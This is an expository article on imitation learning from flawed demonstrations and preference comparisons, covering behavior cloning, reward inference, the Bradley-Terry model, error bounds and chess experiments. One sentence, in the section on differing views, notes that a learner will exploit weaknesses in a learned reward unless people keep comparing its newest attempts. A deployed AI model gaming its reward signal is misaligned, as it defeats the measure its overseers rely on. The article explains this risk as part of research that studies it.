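# Learning policies that outperform their demonstrators from rankings and comparisons

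## Demonstrations, comparisons and what counts as beating a demonstrator

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from examples of someone performing it. Robot builders use it because showing a task is often easier than writing a formula that measures how well it is done. The examples include the demonstrator's flaws, so a robot that copies a slow and shaky operator tends to be slow and shaky too.

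One way past this is to also tell the learner which of several flawed attempts went better. Someone who drives a robot arm badly can usually still tell a good run from a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". The gap between recognizing and demonstrating matters beyond robotics because people may want AI systems to do things better than any person can show them, and human examples alone may not be enough for that.

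### A mug, a box and a clumsy operator

In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), people steered a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. A sensor tracked the operator's own hand, the robot hand followed it, and the operator watched the result on a flat screen. After at least ten minutes of practice, novices who saw the robot hand in its ordinary shape succeeded within the 18.8-second limit in 53.3% of their trials. Experienced operators succeeded in 90.0%.

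The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot's wrist is, how its fingers are bent and where the mug is. An *action* is the operator's next command, here a new target for the wrist and fingers, sent twenty times a second. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probabilities of the possible actions. The operator's habits amount to a policy, and so does a neural network that turns camera images into commands. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt as a sequence of states and sometimes actions.

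A *reward* is a number attached to each moment of an attempt, and the *return*, the total reward collected over the attempt, measures how well it went. If the task gives 5 points when the mug lands in the box and subtracts 1 point for every four seconds, an operator who finishes in eight seconds earns a return of 3, one who takes sixteen seconds earns 1, and one who drops the mug after four seconds, which ends the attempt, earns −1. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that early success counts for more. A policy's return varies from attempt to attempt, so researchers grade the policy by its expected return, the average over many attempts.

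The *true reward* is the task's actual measure of success, here the points for the mug and the penalty for time. In imitation problems, the learner never receives it, and experimenters use it only for evaluation.

### Copying, inferring and optimizing

Given a reward, a programmer can use *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions, observes the resulting rewards, and adjusts its policy to earn a higher return. This can take a very large number of attempts, and it relies on someone having written the reward correctly.

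*Behavior cloning* uses no reward. It trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, treating each recorded moment as a training example. The resulting policy is a *clone* of the demonstrator.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behavior. Reinforcement learning then optimizes this *learned reward* in place of the true one. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes cloning as learning "how" an expert solves a task and inverse reinforcement learning as learning "why" the expert acts that way.

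The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between cloning an expert and inferring a reward with a robot that must cross a city as fast as possible after watching an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has little basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the expert never visited. A system that infers a reward might instead learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. It can then plan a fast route through streets the expert never drove.

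Inferring the demonstrator's goal might let a policy outperform the demonstrator, since the policy could achieve that goal better than the demonstrator did. Two problems limit this approach. Many reward functions fit the same behavior, including one that is zero everywhere and so makes any behavior optimal. The usual methods also look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so if the operator hesitates over the mug, they look for a reward that favors hesitating. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, describe this as seeking a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations. Their own method, T-REX, seeks one that "explains" a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best.

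### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A *comparison* is a judgment that one trajectory is better than another. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a person watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and could prefer one, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some tasks. A *ranking* orders several trajectories from worst to best and implies a comparison for every pair, so ranking twelve trajectories gives 66 comparisons.

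People do not judge with perfect consistency, especially between attempts of similar quality. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this by turning two returns into a probability. If attempt A has return R(A) and attempt B has return R(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

The operator who finished in eight seconds earned a return of 3, and the one who took sixteen earned a return of 1. The probability that a judge prefers the faster attempt is e^3 / (e^3 + e^1) = 20.09 / 22.80, or about 0.88, so the judge picks the slower one about 12% of the time.

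The probability of a preference depends only on the difference between the two returns, so returns of 103 and 101 also give 0.88, and equal returns give one half. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Multiplying both returns by ten increases the difference to 20 and makes the preference all but certain, so the scale of the returns reflects how reliable the judge is assumed to be. Real judges also make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would lower the 0.88 to about 0.84.

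Reward learning uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the unknown returns from the judge's choices, so nobody has to score the attempts. A program proposes a learned reward, adds it up over each attempt, and computes the probability of each choice the judge made. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of its probability. If the learned reward gives the two mug attempts returns of 3 and 1, the penalty is 0.13 if the judge preferred the first and 2.13 if the judge preferred the second. The program then adjusts the learned reward to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons.

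### Four bars

"Better than the demonstrator" can mean several things, and a learner may meet one standard but not another. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) defines two. A policy extrapolates beyond the demonstrator if its expected return is higher than the average return of the demonstrations, and beyond the best demonstration if its expected return is higher than the highest return among them. Suppose the operator's four recorded attempts with the mug earned 3, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 1 and the best is 3, so a policy with an expected return of 2 extrapolates beyond the demonstrator but not beyond the best demonstration.

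How much it means to beat the **average demonstration** depends on who supplied the demonstrations. In the mug study, the novices with the ordinary view succeeded in 320 of 600 trials and the experts in 360 of 400, so the average success rate across all attempts was 68%. A learner that succeeded 75% of the time would beat that average but fall well short of the experts' 90%. *Transcendence* (2024), which studies models that learn from several experts, therefore defines outperformance as exceeding the best expert's average reward, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) keeps that definition.

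Beating the **best demonstration** is usually harder than beating the demonstrator's average, because it compares the learner's average with the demonstrator's luckiest attempt. With a single demonstration, the best and the average are the same, and recording more attempts can raise the best score but never lower it. Some rewards make the best demonstration impossible to beat. If the mug task gave one point for success and nothing for speed, any operator who ever succeeded would already have a perfect demonstration.

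A policy that meets this standard is not necessarily good, either. On the video game Pong, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, the best demonstration given to T-REX scored −6. The learner averaged −2.0, which was better but still a losing score. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022) sets a stricter goal, behavior "unambiguously better" than all the human demonstrations. That means at least as good on every measure of cost at once, so nobody has to decide how to weigh smoothness against time.

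Recorded demonstrations may fall well short of the **best the demonstrator could do**. In *ALOHA Lightning*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed robots on household tasks. In the common method, an operator moves a pair of leader arms and the robot's arms follow. This makes people slow and careful, and the robot copies their slowness. A policy trained this way took 16.05 seconds to clear a table of dishes, while one trained on demonstrations in which people guided the robot's arms by hand took 6.81 seconds. A learner that started from the slow recordings and got down to ten seconds would look much better than its teachers but would still be slower than what people can do when guiding the arms by hand. The results tables for T-REX and for D-REX, the method of Brown, Goo and Niekum, don't include this comparison. In most of those experiments the demonstrator was a half-trained program,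 for which "the best it could do" has no clear meaning.

The fourth claim, that a method beats **a clone of the demonstrator**, is weaker. Clones often do worse than the people or programs they copy, so this comparison can make a method look better than it is. On the racing game Enduro, the demonstrations for T-REX averaged 39.8, and a clone trained only on observations, without the demonstrator's actions, scored 8. A method that scored 30 would nearly quadruple the clone's score and still fall short of the average demonstration. A clone can also outscore its demonstrator. In the D-REX experiments on Q\*bert, another Atari game, the demonstrations averaged 770 and the best reached 850, while the clone averaged about 1,014, with a wide spread. The D-REX results on Seaquest were more typical, with 524 for the average demonstration, 720 for the best, 530 for the clone and 801 for D-REX.

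Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) propose a different standard in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. They note that people often settle for what is good enough. A novice, for example, may be content to land a simulated lunar lander without crashing, however jerkily. The researchers aim for behavior that each demonstrator would accept, and they observe that matching the demonstrators' average does not guarantee this in each case.

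All four bars are measured on the true reward, which has to be carefully hidden from the learner. In the Atari experiments with T-REX, the researchers blanked out the on-screen score and number of remaining lives because a network could otherwise have read them. The true reward can also leak in more subtly when results are selected. The published D-REX figure for each task is the best of three training runs as graded by the true reward, and a user without access to that reward could not have picked out the best run. Outside games and simulators there is often no true reward to compute, and some simulated behaviors lack one too. For behaviors such as a simulated backflip, Christiano and colleagues had to rely on people watching videos.

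### Where the views part

The most cautious view is that copying leaves a policy near its demonstrators' average level, because the policy is trained only to match their actions. Others hold that copying alone can be enough to outperform the demonstrators when there are many of them, since a learner can combine their strengths. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) estimate who is skilled in which states, without any rankings, and report policies that can outperform even the best demonstrator. T-REX assumes that ranked attempts reveal the demonstrator's goal, and that a learner can then get closer to that goal than any of the attempts did. D-REX assumes that rankings need no judge, because a clone gets steadily worse as more random actions are mixed into its behavior. Christiano and colleagues hold that people should keep comparing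 the learner's newest attempts, because otherwise the learner will find and exploit weaknesses in a reward fitted to its old ones.

Much of the disagreement is about the learned reward. A ranking rules out many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, but it may leave several that agree on the demonstrations and disagree about better behavior. A reward fitted to clumsy attempts may also fail to give sensible scores to skillful ones. Even when a learner clearly outperforms its demonstrators, some of the improvement may come from the very large number of practice attempts in reinforcement learning rather than from the comparisons. Judges make mistakes, so it matters how many a method can tolerate. The best-known results come from Atari games and simulated robots, and it is unclear how well they hold for physical robots and language models.

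## The view that copying stays near the demonstrator's level

Many researchers expect a cloned policy to perform about as well as its demonstrator, and usually somewhat worse. They reason that behavior cloning doesn't train a policy to outperform the person or program it copies, and that small copying errors lower its performance. Remedies for these errors, such as asking the demonstrator for more help, bring the policy closer to the demonstrator's level but not past it.

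### The loss is lowest for a perfect copy

At each recorded step, the training program looks up the probability that the clone gives to the action the demonstrator actually took. It adds minus the logarithm of that probability to a running total, the *loss*:

loss = sum over recorded steps of −log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the clone's probability of taking action a in state s. The program then adjusts the clone to make the loss as small as possible.

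Suppose the mug operator closes the robot's fingers at the right moment in 70% of attempts and too early in the other 30%, from states that look the same. If the clone closes them at the right moment with probability q, its average loss at this step is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7 and rises on both sides, to 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. Setting the derivative to zero confirms that the minimum is at exactly q = 0.7. A clone that almost always got the timing right, with q = 0.99, would have a loss of 1.389, more than twice the minimum. The same calculation works for any number of actions, so the loss is lowest when the clone reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities, including the mistakes.

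The formula does not include reward. If the operator had closed the fingers too early in 70% of attempts, the clone with the lowest loss would do the same, because the recordings do not label which action is the mistake.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) extends this from single steps to whole trajectories. A policy and its environment together determine the probability of each trajectory, and minimizing the loss selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most likely. Foster and colleagues prove that the clone's probabilities for whole trajectories approach the demonstrator's as recordings accumulate. Their proof assumes that the policies available to the clone include the demonstrator's own, a condition called *realizability*, but not that the demonstrator performs well.

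This is the strongest form of the cap. A policy's expected return depends only on how likely each trajectory is, so if the clone's trajectory probabilities converge to the demonstrator's, its expected return does too. With n recorded attempts and N candidate policies, the two expected returns differ by at most the range of possible returns times the square root of 2 ln(N/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, ten thousand attempts and δ = 5%, that is about 6% of the range. More data shrinks this limit, which applies equally to how much worse or better the clone can be than the demonstrator.

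The bound is far less useful for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent so many policies that the bound rules nothing out until there are more than 44 million demonstrations. The theorem shows what level cloning approaches as the number of demonstrations grows, but a clone trained on ten demonstrations may be far from that level.

### Matching averages, and rewards that justify the demonstrator

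Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a different way to copy in 2004, and their guarantee shows the cap even more plainly. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, which are measurable properties of a state, with weights the learner does not know. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s and w is the list of weights, the reward is w · φ(s). A policy's expected return is w · μ, where μ lists its total for each feature over an attempt, averaged across attempts.

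Their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature totals are within a small distance ε of the expert's. If the weights are scaled so that w has length at most 1, then

|V(learner) − V(expert)| = |w · (μ_learner − μ_expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_learner − μ_expert‖ ≤ ε,

where V is the expected return. The learner never needs to find out what the weights are, because whatever they are, equal feature totals give equal returns.

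The operator's four mug attempts earned 3, 1, 1 and −1. Three succeeded, and the four took 8, 16, 16 and 4 seconds, an average of 11. A success earns 5 points and each second takes off a quarter of a point, so the operator's average score is 5 × 0.75 − 11/4 = 1. A learner that matches the success rate to within 0.02 and the average time to within 0.4 seconds must average between 0.8 and 1.2. A learner that always succeeded in 8 seconds would average 3, but the algorithm would reject it as a poor match.

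Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that under this guarantee the learner does almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". Extra demonstrations don't remove the upper limit, since they shrink ε on both sides. Syed and Schapire give an algorithm that does remove it when the learner also knows which features are good and which are bad, but the demonstrations don't supply that information. The two-sided bound also requires the features to cover everything the true reward depends on. If the true reward counts spilled coffee and no feature records it, a learner with the expert's feature totals could spill more than the expert or less.

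Standard inverse reinforcement learning has the same cap for a different reason. If the demonstrator's return under the learned reward is within ε of the best possible, reinforcement learning can raise that return by at most ε. The learned reward therefore gives little incentive to remove the operator's hesitation over the mug. The optimized policy might still score higher than the demonstrator on the true reward, but only because of an unintended difference between the two rewards.

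The city-driving robot avoided this problem because its expert chose fast routes. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues consider less capable demonstrators. Some can do a task well by hand but struggle to control a robot to do it, and others lack the precision or timing to do it well at all. A reward fitted to make their demonstrations look optimal will encode the effects of these limitations as if they were preferences.

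### Small errors over long tasks

Clones usually fall short of even this level. A clone learns from states that the demonstrator reached, so a mistake may put it in a state that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers call this change in states *distribution shift* and the resulting accumulation of mistakes *compounding error*.

Suppose a robot earns one point for each step it holds the mug in a 1,000-step task. The demonstrator never drops it. The clone has a 0.1% chance of dropping it at each step and cannot pick it up again. Its chance of still holding the mug after t steps is 0.999 to the power t, and summing this over 1,000 steps gives an expected 632 points, about 63% of the demonstrator's score. The same clone would get about 95% of the demonstrator's score on a 100-step task and 10% on a 10,000-step task.

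Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on this damage. If the clone errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's states, and each step is worth at most one point, then over T steps it loses at most T²ε points on average. This is because the chance of any slip is at most Tε, and a slip can lose at most all T points. For the short version of the mug task, the limit is 10 points out of 100, and the clone loses about 5. At 1,000 steps the limit is 1,000 points, which is the whole score, so it no longer guarantees anything.

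The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training, it is given the correct previous item and errs 0.1% of the time. When it runs on its own predictions, one mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. Over 1,000 items, the paper's formula gives about 284 expected mistakes, compared with the one mistake the training error would suggest.

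Ross and colleagues show that if the demonstrator could recover from any slip while losing at most u points, and the clone errs with probability ε on the states it reaches itself, the loss is at most uTε. If each slip loses at most 5 points, the 1,000-step clone would lose at most 5 points in total rather than 368. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims for a low error rate on the states the clone reaches. It runs the current clone, asks the expert what to do in each of those states, adds the answers to the data and trains again. This needs an expert who stays available, and because the training target is still the expert's action, a perfect run of DAgger reproduces the expert.

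For years the quadratic bound was the standard explanation of why cloning fails on long tasks. Foster and colleagues found that much of the problem came from how earlier researchers measured errors. Their own measure is how often the clone and the demonstrator disagree at any point in an attempt, rather than the average disagreement per step. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so that disagreement can be measured on either one's states, and the shift between the two sets of states adds no error. With the logarithmic loss, the chance of any disagreement in an attempt falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations and does not depend on the length of the task. The points lost then grow linearly with length when each step is worth up to one point, and do not grow with length when the total return stays within a fixed range.

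This fits with the mug example, because a longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from. If 1,000-step recordings bring the error down to 0.1% per step, the same number of 10,000-step recordings could bring it down to 0.01%. The clone would then keep about 63% on the longer task instead of 10%.

The linear result requires a deterministic demonstrator, one who always takes the same action in the same state. The clone must be able to represent the demonstrator and must share parameters across time steps, as ordinary neural networks do. If the clone uses a separate policy for every step, or the demonstrator acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. The case of a partly random demonstrator matters here because flawed human demonstrators are rarely consistent.

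Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural networks trained with reinforcement learning. For a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beam Rider, the gap between the clone and the expert did not grow as they lengthened the task. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert.

Robots raise a further difficulty because their actions are continuous quantities. A clone's command is always slightly off, and some physical systems amplify the error at every step. A one-millimeter error that grows 5% per step reaches 13 centimeters after 100 steps. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, build on a proof that in some such systems no learning algorithm can avoid exponential error growth if it has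 only ordinary demonstrations. They prove that two common practices prevent this growth. If the system is stable when left alone, the policy can commit to a short sequence of actions before taking its next observation. Otherwise, the people collecting data can add random disturbances while the expert acts, so that the recordings include the expert's corrections. Both practices bring the robot closer to the expert's path.

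The same rate of copying errors can do more harm when the demonstrator is flawed. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire bound how far a clone falls short of its demonstrator, using the rate ε at which it mispredicts the demonstrator's actions. For an arbitrary demonstrator, the shortfall is at most proportional to the square root of ε, so halving the bound requires cutting ε to a quarter. For a nearly optimal demonstrator, it is at most proportional to ε, plus the small amount by which the demonstrator misses the optimum. Syed and Schapire explain the difference with an optimal expert who picks at random between two equally good actions. A clone that always picks the first mispredicts half the time but loses nothing. If a flawed demonstrator varies between a good action and a bad one, the same misprediction can make the clone perform much worse.

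### Copying in language models

Training a language model on example answers, known as *supervised fine-tuning*, is behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. The theory therefore applies to language models, and in 2026 researchers tested some of its predictions.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, first made sure that the student could represent its expert. They made the expert by improving a small model with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles or mathematics problems, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the expert's answers. The student matched the expert's accuracy. A second method, in which the student writes its own answers and the expert supplies probabilities for them, did no better and was no faster.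 As Foster and colleagues' theory predicts, the student showed no sign of compounding error and stopped at the expert's level.

The outcome changed when the expert was too strong for the student to imitate. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Zhang and colleagues used a much larger expert, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of them. The fine-tuned student solved far fewer. Task length can't fully explain the gap, because they also prove that one can arise when the entire answer counts as a single action. A strong expert may write compact solutions that a small model cannot reproduce, while the longer solutions the small model could manage rarely appear in the data. If the student can use only one expert answer in a hundred, it may need about a hundred times as many demonstrations.

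In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether fine-tuning should aim to match the demonstrator's probabilities. A mathematics problem may have millions of acceptable written solutions, and the user needs only one. They construct a case in which the possible answers to every question are 0 and 1. The learner does not know whether only 0 is correct or both are, and the demonstrator always answers 0. If the clone may use any policy that is correct under at least one of these possibilities, it can memorize the answers it has seen and answer 1 to every new question without raising its training loss. If only 0 is correct and nearly all test questions are new, the clone's accuracy can be close to zero however many demonstrations it had, even though the demonstrator was never wrong.

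Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that avoids this failure by narrowing down which answers are correct instead of modeling the demonstrator. It needs more demonstrations when the demonstrator makes mistakes, in line with Syed and Schapire's result. Its stated goal is to score no more than ε below the demonstrator, which allows the learner to outperform the demonstrator but doesn't require it to.

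### Clones measured against their demonstrators

The D-REX experiments of Brown and colleagues include clones on nine tasks, so they are a convenient check on this view. The clones copied half-trained programs, using a recording of 1,000 steps for the two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and ten recorded games for each Atari title.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone |
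|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 943.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | −115.9 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524.0 | 2,216.0 | 1,268.6 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.75 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134.0 | 83.4 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 |
| Q\*bert | 770.0 | 850.0 | 1,013.75 |
| Seaquest | 524.0 | 720.0 | 530.0 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930.0 | 426.5 |

Six of the nine clones scored below the average demonstration. Five of them scored between 79% (Space Invaders) and 98% (Enduro) of that average, and the HalfCheetah clone did far worse. This is roughly what we would expect if the demonstrator's level is the target and copying errors lower the score.

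The clones on Pong, Seaquest and Q\*bert beat the demonstrators' average, and the one on Q\*bert also beat the best demonstration. None of these results is strong. The clone led by 6 points on Seaquest, where its scores had a standard deviation of 110, and by 244 points on Q\*bert, where the standard deviation was 721. Reporting the best of three runs also tends to overstate the performance of a method whose results vary a lot. Pong is the most convincing of the three, with a lead of 4.9 points and a standard deviation of 9.5 over 20 games, though the demonstrators' average comes from only a few games.

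Brown and colleagues also ran GAIL, a method that trains the learner to behave so much like the demonstrator that a second network cannot tell them apart. Like Abbeel and Ng's method, it aims to match the demonstrator, and it scored below the average demonstration on six of the nine tasks. On Hopper, however, it scored 2,700, more than twice the score of the best demonstration. With limited data and imperfect optimization, an algorithm that tries to match the demonstrator can end up outperforming it.

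### What kind of limit this is

Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, state a broad version of this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that imitating humans, on its own, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" on many important subjects. This leaves open whether imitation could do so on other subjects or when combined with other methods.

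Their reasons differ from the mathematical ones. They argue that the supply of high-quality human data is running out and that new theorems or technologies can't be copied from data that doesn't contain them. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, using a proof checker to identify which ones worked, and later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a reliable reward can take a system far beyond its examples, but weaker evidence about how far copying alone could have gone.

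Silver and Sutton also apply their objection to human comparisons. They argue that when a person judges an action without seeing its consequences, the learner can't discover strategies that the person fails to appreciate. If they are right, a learner trained on judgments instead of demonstrations could outperform people, but only with strategies that people can recognize as good.

The mathematics of cloning supports their word "likely" and nothing stronger. The loss does not reward a clone for improving on the demonstrator, and the guarantees all measure its performance relative to the demonstrator's. But the results of Ross and Bagnell and of Syed and Schapire on cloning only limit how far below the demonstrator's level it can fall. Limits in both directions require either a reward built entirely from known features, or both a policy class that includes the demonstrator and a great deal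 of data, which ten recorded games do not provide. A clone may also outperform the demonstrator because it copies inexactly and averages away random mistakes.

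## The view that copying alone can beat the demonstrators

Researchers have reported cloned policies that outperform their demonstrators since the earliest experiments with behavior cloning. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) traces the method to a 1990 study by Donald Michie and two colleagues, who recorded people balancing a pole and had a program learn rules from the recordings. They noticed that the rules could control the pole better than the people had, a result that became known as the *clean-up effect*.

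### Smoother than the pilot

In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues repeated the experiment with a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from takeoff to landing, producing about 90,000 recorded events. A program turned each pilot's recordings into decision trees, which are flowcharts of tests on readings such as airspeed and altitude. Each path through a tree ends in a control setting, such as a gentle pull on the stick.

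The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly. Sammut's explanation is that any pilot's log contains many spurious actions, caused by inconsistency and by corrections after lapses of attention. The program simplified its trees by cutting off branches that rested on little evidence, which seems to have removed most of these actions. Each path then ended in the setting the pilot usually chose.

*Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) also describes autopilots that flew a simulated F-16 with tighter control than the human they copied. Sammut describes a clone that moved loads with a simulated container crane better than its trainer did, and a cloned scheduler for a telephone factory that did at least as well as the human scheduler.

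Clones did not reliably outperform their demonstrators. Bratko writes in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* that the effect had been "occasionally observed in all the domains", but that the methods did not guarantee a working clone from a given set of recordings. The clones also performed badly when the task changed. Bain and Sammut (2001) add in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* that a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside its training data. An autopilot that flies more smoothly than its pilot in calm air but crashes in turbulence outperforms the pilot on only one measure. One partial remedy was to add turbulence to the simulator while people flew, so that the recordings showed them recovering.

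### Taking the most common action

The clean-up effect is possible because a clone does not have to sample actions with the demonstrator's probabilities. It can instead always take the action to which it assigns the highest probability.

Suppose a demonstrator must make ten decisions in a row, with five possible actions at each. The demonstrator picks the right action 60% of the time and each of the four wrong ones 10% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. A clone that samples from the same probabilities has the same chance, but a clone that always takes the most likely action gets all ten right every time.

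The right action only needs to be the most common one. The result would be the same if it came up 30% of the time and seven wrong actions came up 10% of the time each. The resulting attempt may also be one that nobody recorded. There is about a 26% chance that 50 attempts by the 60% demonstrator include at least one without mistakes.

Now suppose the demonstrator habitually makes the same error, taking one particular wrong action 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. Always choosing the most likely action removes scattered errors, but here it makes the clone choose the wrong action at every step, so the clone does worse than the demonstrator.

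The clone also needs enough data to learn which action is most common. If the demonstrator chooses the right one of two actions 60% of the time, that action will be in the majority only about 75% of the time with 11 recorded choices, and about 98% of the time with 101. Few states in a real task recur that often, so a clone has to pool evidence from similar states, and it can err when states that look alike need different actions.

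### Chess players rated below 1,000

The best-known modern test of this idea is the chess study *Transcendence*, which used about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. It trained three models, restricted to games between players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. Each was a neural network with 50 million parameters that learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models never received the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

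The researchers then varied the *temperature*, a number that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely choices. At temperature τ, the probability of move y is

P(y) = e^(q(y)/τ) / Σ e^(q(y′)/τ),

where q(y) is the model's score for the move and the sum runs over all possible moves. If the scores are logarithms of the learned probabilities, a temperature of 1 gives those probabilities back. Lower temperatures shift weight toward the most likely move, and near zero the model almost always plays it. In the example with five actions, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the right action from 60% to 90%, and 0.25 raises it to 99.7%.

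To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500, although another passage in the paper gives the first a rating of about 1,450. The first model therefore outperformed every player in its data by roughly 450 to 500 points, and the second by roughly 200. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76% against the weaker player, and a 450-point lead about 93%. The third model, capped at 1,500, did not exceed its cap.

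The paper also proves that lowering the temperature was necessary in its simplified setting. Suppose k experts are equally likely to have supplied each example, and all of them face the same situations. A perfect clone's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward R is the average of theirs:

R(clone) = (R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)) / k ≤ R(best expert).

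A clone of two experts who earn average rewards of 0.5 and 0.7 earns 0.6. Sampling from the clone at low temperature can raise its reward above 0.6, because the averaged policy's most likely action can be better than any expert's typical action.

Copying can beat the demonstrators even when no single expert is good overall. For example, five experts might each be perfect in a different fifth of the situations and choose at random among ten actions in the rest. Each expert is then right 28% of the time. In any given situation, the average of their policies gives the right action a probability of 28% and each wrong action 8%, so a policy that copies this average and takes the most likely action is always right. This depends on the experts' errors being random where they lack skill. If four of the five made the same mistake in a situation, the most likely action would be wrong.

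Real chess players fall well short of this ideal. In 100 games by the model capped at 1,000, low temperature raised its average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by 2.15 percentage points per move compared with ordinary sampling, and by more than 5 points in some positions. At the lowest temperature, the model's move matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The researchers attribute the gain to the fact that weak players' games are often decided by a few serious blunders, and different players blunder in different ways.

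They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its training data. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random errors, while a 1,500 player may not resemble a 2,000 player in the same way. The recorded moves in common positions did vary less in the data with higher rating caps. But three models are little evidence for this explanation. The two successful models reached about the same rating despite different training data, and the third did not exceed it. A limit set by the network's size or by having to play without seeing the board could also explain these results.

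The researchers ran two smaller tests. In one, a simple classifier trained on labels from five artificial experts outperformed the best of them when the experts' errors varied enough and the temperature was low. In the other, lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. That test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it shows that removing noise helps, but not that the models outperformed those people. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) distinguishes the removal of scattered errors from cases where a model draws on whichever expert is skilled at a given input.

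### Working out who is skilled

Voting gives every demonstrator the same weight, which is a poor choice when most of them are bad. Another approach is to estimate which demonstrators or actions are good and learn mainly from those. The method of Beliaev and colleagues, ILEED, does this without any labels. It assumes that in state s, demonstrator i follows a good policy π with probability e and otherwise picks at random:

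π_i(a | s) = e_i(s) π(a | s) + (1 − e_i(s)) / (number of actions).

A program searches for the policy π and the skill levels e_i(s) that make the recordings most likely. If one operator nearly always closes the robot's fingers at the same moment and another closes them at scattered times, the recordings are most likely when the first has a high skill level and the second a low one. Since e depends on the state, an operator can be skilled at grasping the mug but not at placing it.

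In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that real mistakes are seldom random. A group of operators who all close the fingers too early would look skilled under ILEED's assumption that mistakes are random. Their competing method, LEOS-IL, allows the bad behavior to follow a pattern. It treats each demonstrator's recordings as a mixture of steps from one good policy and one bad policy. A demonstrator's *expertise* is the share of good steps, and the program is given neither the shares nor labels showing which steps are good.

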